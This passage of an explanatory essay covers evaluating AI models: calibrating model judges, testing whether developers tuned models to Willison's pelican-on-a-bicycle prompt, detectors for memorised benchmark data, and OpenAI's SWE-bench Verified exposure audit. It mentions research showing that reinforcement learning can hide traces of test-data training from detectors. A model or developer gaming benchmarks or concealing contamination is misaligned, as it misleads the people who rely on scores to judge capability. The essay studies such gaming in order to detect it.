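Here h is the share of the sample that people marked correct, j is the share of the sample the judge accepted, J is the share of all the answers it accepted, and λ sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people mark 57% of the sample correct, while the judge accepts 60% of the sample and 62% of all the answers. With λ at 0.7, the estimate is 57 + 0.7 × (62 − 60) = 58.4%. The judge's verdicts suggest the sample was slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate moves up.

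In the example, thousands of judge verdicts would make 200 human labels about as informative as 400 for model A and 280 for model B. The benefit is smaller for B because the judge makes more mistakes on B's answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that when the judge gives marks on a scale rather than a yes or no, matching those marks to trusted labels needed less data than correcting for error rates. It also found that correcting for error rates can be safer when the evaluator cannot control which answers get labels.

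### When a model judge is the better choice

A model judge makes most sense when there are many outputs and the differences between models are large. If 40% of the answers are wrong, and the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers is 20 percentage points higher for one model than for another, this bias can add at most eight points to the first model's lead. It cannot explain a 30-point lead, so an evaluator who has measured the judge's errors can trust the ranking even without an exact correction.

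A model may also be a better judge than a hurried person, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because it can read a long passage in full in a few seconds. If its measured error rates are lower than the person's and similar for all the models it judges, there is little reason to prefer the person. Baumann and colleagues, who oppose AI-written reviews, accept that models may be suitable for finding formatting mistakes and invented references, because people can quickly check what the models report.

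People should make the final decision in close contests and on questions of taste. A reviewer with 5,000 outputs could have two model judges mark them all, then read every output the two marked differently. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the rest, since both models may have marked a convincing wrong answer as correct.

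## Checking whether a model was tuned to a known prompt

A careful judge can tell whether a pelican is well drawn, but not whether the model has improved in general or its developer trained it on pelicans. When readers ask Willison how he knows that developers don't train for his prompt, his main answer is that they would get caught. In November 2025 he promised that if a model ever drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would ask it to draw various other creatures on other vehicles. If those drawings were notably worse, everyone could see that the developer had trained for the pelican prompt.

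He also argued that the best models still drew pelicans that looked "laughably awful", so any training for the test wasn't working well. And he cited a statement by Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, "we do not hill climb on svg art", meaning that the company does not keep adjusting its models to raise their scores on such drawings. His joke about tricking developers into drawing him a great pelican suggests he wouldn't much mind being wrong.

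The argument from bad drawings weakened as the drawings improved. In February 2026, Willison (2026, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*) praised a Google model for what he thought was the best pelican so far. McLaughlin's denial covers only one company at one date. The promise to try other animals is the strongest of the three, but Willison made it in public, so developers knew which check to expect. A model trained on similar scenes with other animals would pass it. A week after the Deep Think pelican, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and boasted of its SVG animation. Jeff Dean's video for the release included the pelican, a giraffe driving a tiny car and a dachshund driving a limousine. Willison (2026, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*) quoted his promise beside the video and praised the team highly for showing what older models could not do.

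By July 2026, Willison thought Google might have optimised for drawing any animal on any vehicle. In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026), he also considered the link between good pelicans and good models "mostly severed". GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, though he did not believe it was as capable as Fable 5. Either tuning to the test or an innocent difference in how much each developer cares about drawing would produce this pattern, and a few pictures are not enough to tell which is responsible.

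### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

Two days after that post, Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, published the first large test of the suspicion. His eight animals ranged from the flamingo and heron, which resemble pelicans, to the whale, which doesn't. The six vehicles were a bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat. Seven models from seven developers drew every combination three times, with wording almost identical to Willison's:

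8 animals × 6 vehicles × 3 drawings × 7 models = 1,008 drawings

A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each picture from 1 to 5 for the animal, the vehicle and how well the two fitted together. The picture's score was the average of the three. Castillo also looked through the pictures before analysing them, and no model's pelicans on bicycles seemed noticeably better than its other pictures.

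The ratings agreed, with pelicans sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and the pelican on a bicycle 42nd of the 48 combinations. This is weak evidence against tuning, because bicycles are hard to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in two-thirds of the bicycle pictures. Even if a developer trained a model on bicycles, it could still draw skateboards better.

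Castillo therefore used a regression, a calculation that splits each score into parts:

score = model's general level + difficulty of the combination + pelican boost + bicycle boost + pelican-on-bicycle boost + chance

He estimated the three boosts for each model relative to the average of all seven. Suppose a model usually scores 0.2 points above average, including on other prompts with a pelican or a bicycle. If it scores 0.7 points above average on a pelican riding a bicycle, its boost for that exact combination is 0.5.

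The pelican boosts ran from −0.11 to +0.14, and none was close to significant. The bicycle boosts ran from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (p = 0.022). GLM-5.2 had the largest boost for the exact combination, +0.35, but its p-value was 0.12.

Gemini's bicycles pass the usual 5% threshold, but Castillo ran 21 tests, three for each of seven models. If no developer had tuned anything, he could still expect about one false alarm, since 21 × 0.05 = 1.05. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

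1 − 0.95^21 ≈ 66%

The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 21, or about 0.0024. Gemini's p-value is about nine times that threshold, so it doesn't pass. Someone who had predicted beforehand that Gemini would be unusually good at bicycles could fairly have tested that one prediction at the 5% level, but Castillo had not predicted this.

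He also looked for signs that models had memorised a particular picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, and no other combination faced right every time. But 81% of bicycle pictures and 78% of pelican pictures faced right, compared with 60% of the whole collection. If those two tendencies simply add up, about 91% of pelicans on bicycles should face right, and 21 out of 21 would happen about 14% of the time. Bicycles have their chains on the right, so photographs usually show that side, with the front wheel pointing right.

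Repeated details were no better as evidence of tuning, because they also appeared with prompts that aren't famous. Every picture of a flamingo in a boat included a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves.

In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Willison (2026) called the experiment excellent and admitted that he had only done random spot checks. His promise to catch a cheat had therefore relied on a much weaker test than Castillo's.

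### How large a boost could go unnoticed

Castillo warns that his confidence intervals are wide, at about ±0.6 points on average. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the standard error is about 0.31. To have an 80% chance of detecting a boost at the 5% level, the experiment needs the true boost to be about 2.8 standard errors:

2.8 × 0.306 ≈ 0.86 points

Only four points separate the worst possible picture from the best, so this is a large improvement, such as from 3.5 to almost 4.4. At the stricter threshold for 21 tests, the improvement would have to be about 1.2 points. If a developer had tuned its model enough to raise its pelican scores by half a point, the experiment would probably have missed it.

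The ±0.6 seems to describe the intervals for the exact combination. Castillo's p-values imply intervals of only about ±0.23 for Gemini's and Grok's bicycle boosts, so he had a better chance of detecting tuning to bicycles in general. For GLM-5.2's pelicans on bicycles, the p-value implies an interval from about −0.1 to +0.8, so the data are consistent with anything from no tuning by Z.ai to quite a lot.

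The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of pictures. To detect a boost of 0.3 points instead of 0.86, Castillo would need (0.86 / 0.3)², or roughly eight, times as many pictures. He paid $80 for his original set, so at the same rate the required 8,200 or so would cost about $650.

He could get the same precision for much less money by having each model draw equal numbers of four kinds of picture: pelicans on bicycles, other pelicans, other bicycles and everything else. The boost for the exact combination is calculated from a model's average score for each kind. Each model drew 105 pictures in the "everything else" group but only three pelicans on bicycles, so most of the uncertainty comes from those three. With about 71 pictures of each kind per model, 2,000 pictures in total would be enough to detect a boost of 0.3 points, at a cost of around $160. This assumes that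 scores vary equally for every kind of picture.

More pictures would not fix problems with the judge. Castillo didn't compare the judge's ratings with people's or check whether it gave the same picture the same rating twice, which are two of the steps in validating a model judge. Random errors in the ratings make a real boost harder to detect. A bias toward one developer's style matters less, because it would raise all the ratings in that developer's grid and leave the boosts unchanged.

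Several of his models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, also came from the middle of their developers' ranges. A developer that wanted a good pelican for launch day would have more reason to tune its most expensive model.

### When every developer tunes

Since the regression compares each model with the average, it can't detect tuning that all the models share. If all seven developers used tuning to raise their models' scores for pelicans on bicycles by 0.7 points, the regression would attribute the increase to the combination being easier to draw, and each model's estimated boost would be zero.

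When most developers tune their models to the prompt, comparing each model with the average can point to the wrong developer. If tuning raises the scores of six of the seven models by 0.7 points, the average rises by 0.6. Each tuned model then appears to have a boost of only 0.1, while the untuned model appears to be 0.6 points worse than it should be. If only one developer tunes, its model shows a boost of 0.6, close to the true 0.7.

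Castillo's data allow a partial check for shared tuning. If pelicans on other vehicles score 0.2 below the average for the whole grid, and other animals on bicycles score 0.3 below it, pelicans on bicycles should score about 0.5 below it. A much higher score from all seven models would be suspicious, but it could have another cause, because some animals suit some vehicles better than others. A long-legged bird, for example, may be easier to fit on a bicycle than a whale is. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd, which gives no hint of an unusually high score, since pelicans and bicycles both ranked low.

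A better comparison uses models that predate the prompt. Willison published it in October 2024, so no developer can have tuned an earlier model to it. Many closed models from that time are no longer available, but open-weight models are, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 from September 2024. Suppose the old models score 0.2 points lower on pelicans on bicycles than on the rest of the grid, and the new ones score 0.2 points higher. Scores for pelicans on bicycles have then risen by 0.4 points more than scores for the rest of the grid. That difference would include a boost even if every developer's new models shared it.

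This comparison has a weakness, because many old drawings were so poor that a judge might give nearly all of them 1 out of 5. The average scores for different combinations would then be almost the same, even if some combinations were harder to draw. It would help to have the judge choose the better of two drawings, or to use a scale that separates poor drawings more finely.

Even this comparison would miss a developer that trained on animals and vehicles of every kind, because the whole grid would improve together. Castillo considers general training on SVG drawing, which he calls "SVGmaxxing", more plausible than training on pelicans. Each kind of tuning would need a different comparison:

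| What the developer tuned | What would improve | Comparison that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| This prompt, one developer | That model's pelicans on bicycles | Castillo's grid, with more drawings of the exact combination |
| This prompt, all developers | Everyone's pelicans on bicycles | The same grid drawn by models from before October 2024 |
| Animals on vehicles | The whole grid | Other SVG drawings, such as floor plans and map icons |
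| SVG drawing in general | All SVG drawings | The same scenes in another drawing language, and unrelated programming tasks |

The last two comparisons also need older models, since some drawings are harder than others. A reviewer could add a request that describes the scene without the famous words, such as "a large seabird with a pouched beak pedalling a two-wheeler". A model that depends on the exact wording would do worse on that request than on the original, even if its herons and scooters looked normal.

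Whether training a model to draw SVGs in general counts as cheating depends on what readers think the pelican prompt measures. If the model's floor plans and icons improve as much as its pelicans, the prompt is still a fair test of SVG drawing, though a poor test of programming ability. Readers can adjust for this themselves if the developer says what it trained for.

### Known problems and new ones

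For tests with right answers, the simplest check is to compare a model's results on old problems with its results on similar problems written after its training data ended. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) did this with questions about software projects from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and concluded that models often succeeded mainly by remembering the site's content. Some responses repeated the accepted answers almost word for word, and accuracy dropped substantially when the models were told to ignore what they already knew.

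A lower score on new problems doesn't prove memorisation, because the new problems may be harder. Testing a model that is older than both sets can check for this. If its score also falls, at least part of the difference is due to difficulty.

Small tests also make such comparisons less reliable. The AIME has 30 problems a year across its two papers. If a model solves 27 from last year and 22 from this year, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time even if the two sets were equally familiar and equally hard. New problems may also not be entirely new. The testing project MathArena found that problems similar to several on the 2025 AIME had been online before the contest.

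### Looking for memorised text

An evaluator can also look for traces of the test in the model itself. In a completion test, the evaluator gives the model the first part of a problem and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Researchers gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and it completed 54.6% of them exactly. It completed almost none of the problems written after it was trained.

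In *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), Anand, who works at Meta, measured how often such a test gives false alarms. The study tested seven open-weight models, using AIME problems from 2025 and 2026 as controls. The models can't have memorised the 2026 problems, which are newer than all seven. When the models saw the first 80% of each problem, they still completed 6.2% of the 2026 problems exactly. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which a model can guess from what comes before. When the models saw only 40% or 60% of each problem, they completed none of the control problems exactly.

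Looser scoring made short endings unreliable as a test even when the model was shown only 60% of a problem. Some researchers count a continuation as memorised if it is very similar to the original, not just if it matches exactly. By that standard, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed to have memorised 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with eight or fewer words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. Anand recommends showing no more than 60% of a problem, leaving at least 15 words and preferring exact matches.

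He also compared each model's completions with those of models from other families. If they all produce the same ending, that ending is probably predictable. With that adjustment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct still seemed to remember 11.4% of the problems, while no model outside the Qwen2.5 family exceeded 1.6%. Castillo compared models with one another for much the same reason, and both methods would miss something that every developer had done.

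A clean result is less informative. DeepSeek made two of the tested models by further training models from the Qwen2.5-Math family, which had shown strong recall. The new models showed almost none. They may have lost the exact wording but kept some of the benefit, though Anand notes that this is unproven.

Other detectors use the probabilities that a model assigns to each word. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models:

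- LLM Dataset Inference compares the probabilities for a suspected test with those for similar text that the model has never seen.
- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same, but another AI model writes the comparison text.
- CoDeC puts an example from the test in front of another one. If this doesn't make the second example easier to predict, the model may already know the test.

Together they gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. One part of the study used small samples of text from a public training collection, so the researchers knew which passages the models had trained on. LLM Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference in 12. CoDeC was right in 16, because it reported training every time, even though half of the cases involved none.

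The most accurate method needs text that closely resembles the test but that the model has certainly never seen. Evaluators rarely have such text, and a difference in style between it and the test can cause a false alarm. All three methods also need word probabilities, which many companies don't reveal for their closed models. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that a developer's open record of its training data is better evidence than any of these statistics.

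Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers, makes detection harder still. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a method for identifying problems used at that stage. Given one problem the model had trained on and one it hadn't, the method picked the right one 70% of the time for one model and 64% for another, where guessing would give 50%. Most methods based on word probabilities performed about as well as guessing. Anand also cites *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), which found that a brief round of reinforcement learning could hide signs that a model had learned test data earlier. Because such training is now a normal part of making a model, a developer could hide these signs unintentionally.

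*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that no single detector covers every kind of exposure. Methods that find exact copies do worse when the model has seen a paraphrase. The survey recommends that auditors record what they looked for, what access they had to the model, how they set their thresholds and how often their method gives false alarms. Without those details, two audits can seem to disagree about a model when the auditors were just able to observe different things.

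### How OpenAI showed exposure to SWE-bench Verified

Detection is easier when a test has long and distinctive answers. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the project's code from before the fix, and it must write changes that pass tests it cannot see. The original fixes are public, and AI developers train models on such projects.

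OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI first became suspicious of its own GPT-5.2 because the model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task, from the Django project, needed a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting in about version 4.1 or 4.2.

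OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to draw out details that it hadn't supplied. A model judge assessed how much each reply revealed, and another judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away in the strongest cases. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original repair or specific wording from the task. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini recited details of both a fault and its repair when given only the task's identification number.

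These examples are far stronger evidence than a suspicious score, because nobody could guess a long comment exactly. They show that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't publish the proportion. They don't show that any developer deliberately trained on the benchmark, since a company that trained on Django's public history would have included the repairs without intending to.

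The same audit found that a benchmark's flaws can also help show whether a model has seen its tasks before. Experienced programmers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. A correct fix could fail those tests because it used a different name, but a model that remembered the original fix could supply the right one.

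About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time of the audit was 80.9%. A model might solve some of the flawed tasks by lucky guesses, but a score far above 84% would need an explanation. Evaluators can use faulty questions in other tests the same way, because a model that repeatedly matches the official key's wrong answers has probably seen the key.

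Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how much exposure affects the scores. They first gave four models the description of each task a little at a time, without the code, and asked experts to judge whether the replies contained details the models hadn't been given. Each model's replies contained such details on more than 65% of tasks. This figure includes naming the right file, which a model with good knowledge of Django might infer from the description. On more than 18% of tasks, the models recalled part of the actual repair or its tests, which is harder to explain by inference.

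The researchers then disguised the projects by rewording the descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the parts near the fault, while checking that the programs still behaved the same. For example, a part called "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". The models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. As a control, they applied the same disguise to tasks newer than the models. Success rates on those tasks held up, though the models needed more steps, so the disguise alone doesn't seem to make tasks much harder to solve.

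Memorised repairs may not account for all of the 6 to 14 points. The disguise also keeps a model from using its general familiarity with Django, which would be useful to a programmer who works on Django. If the newer tasks come from less famous projects, the control can't separate that familiarity from memorised repairs.

Replacing an exposed benchmark may solve one problem but introduce another. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning found fewer and milder signs of exposure there, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. But OpenAI later also audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

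Exposure persists in newer models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build whole programs from a specification and measures what share of their 12-token sequences match the public original. More than half of the sequences matched on 24 to 30 tasks for each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but on no tasks for eight other models.

### Recognising a famous prompt

The web text used to train a model probably includes discussions of Willison's pelicans, so the model may be able to name the test when given the prompt. This would not show that its developer trained it to draw better pelicans.

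The difference matters more for the pelican test than for SWE-bench Verified, where a model can pass by remembering the repair. The pelican test has no official answer to remember, and the attempts on the web are mostly bad examples to learn from, so a developer that wanted good pelican drawings would have to collect them or reward the model for producing them.

Some models write out their reasoning before answering, and a reviewer can check it for signs that the model recognizes the prompt. One trace that Willison saved on GitHub in August 2025 (simonw, 2025) begins by treating the prompt as an ordinary request and includes a plan to draw circles for the wheels. A trace from Tencent's Hy4 Preview a year later, quoted in Willison's *163 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*, goes back and forth on whether to add a helmet, since it would hide part of the head. Neither passage mentions a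 benchmark. This is only weak evidence against tuning, because training can improve a drawing without leaving any sign in the model's reasoning.

Recognition could still affect the result if a model puts more work into a prompt it identifies as a test, since extra work can improve the drawing. At its "high" setting, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen used 5,311 tokens and drew a plain pelican. At "xhigh" it used 31,477 and drew one that Willison thought could compete with a more expensive model's. Developers' services usually report the number of tokens, so a reviewer can compare the count for a pelican with those for a heron and a flamingo at the same setting. If the pelican regularly takes twice as many, the reviewer can repeat the comparison with the reworded prompt about a seabird on a two-wheeler. A drop back to the heron's level would suggest that the extra work was caused by the famous wording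 rather than the difficulty of drawing a pelican.
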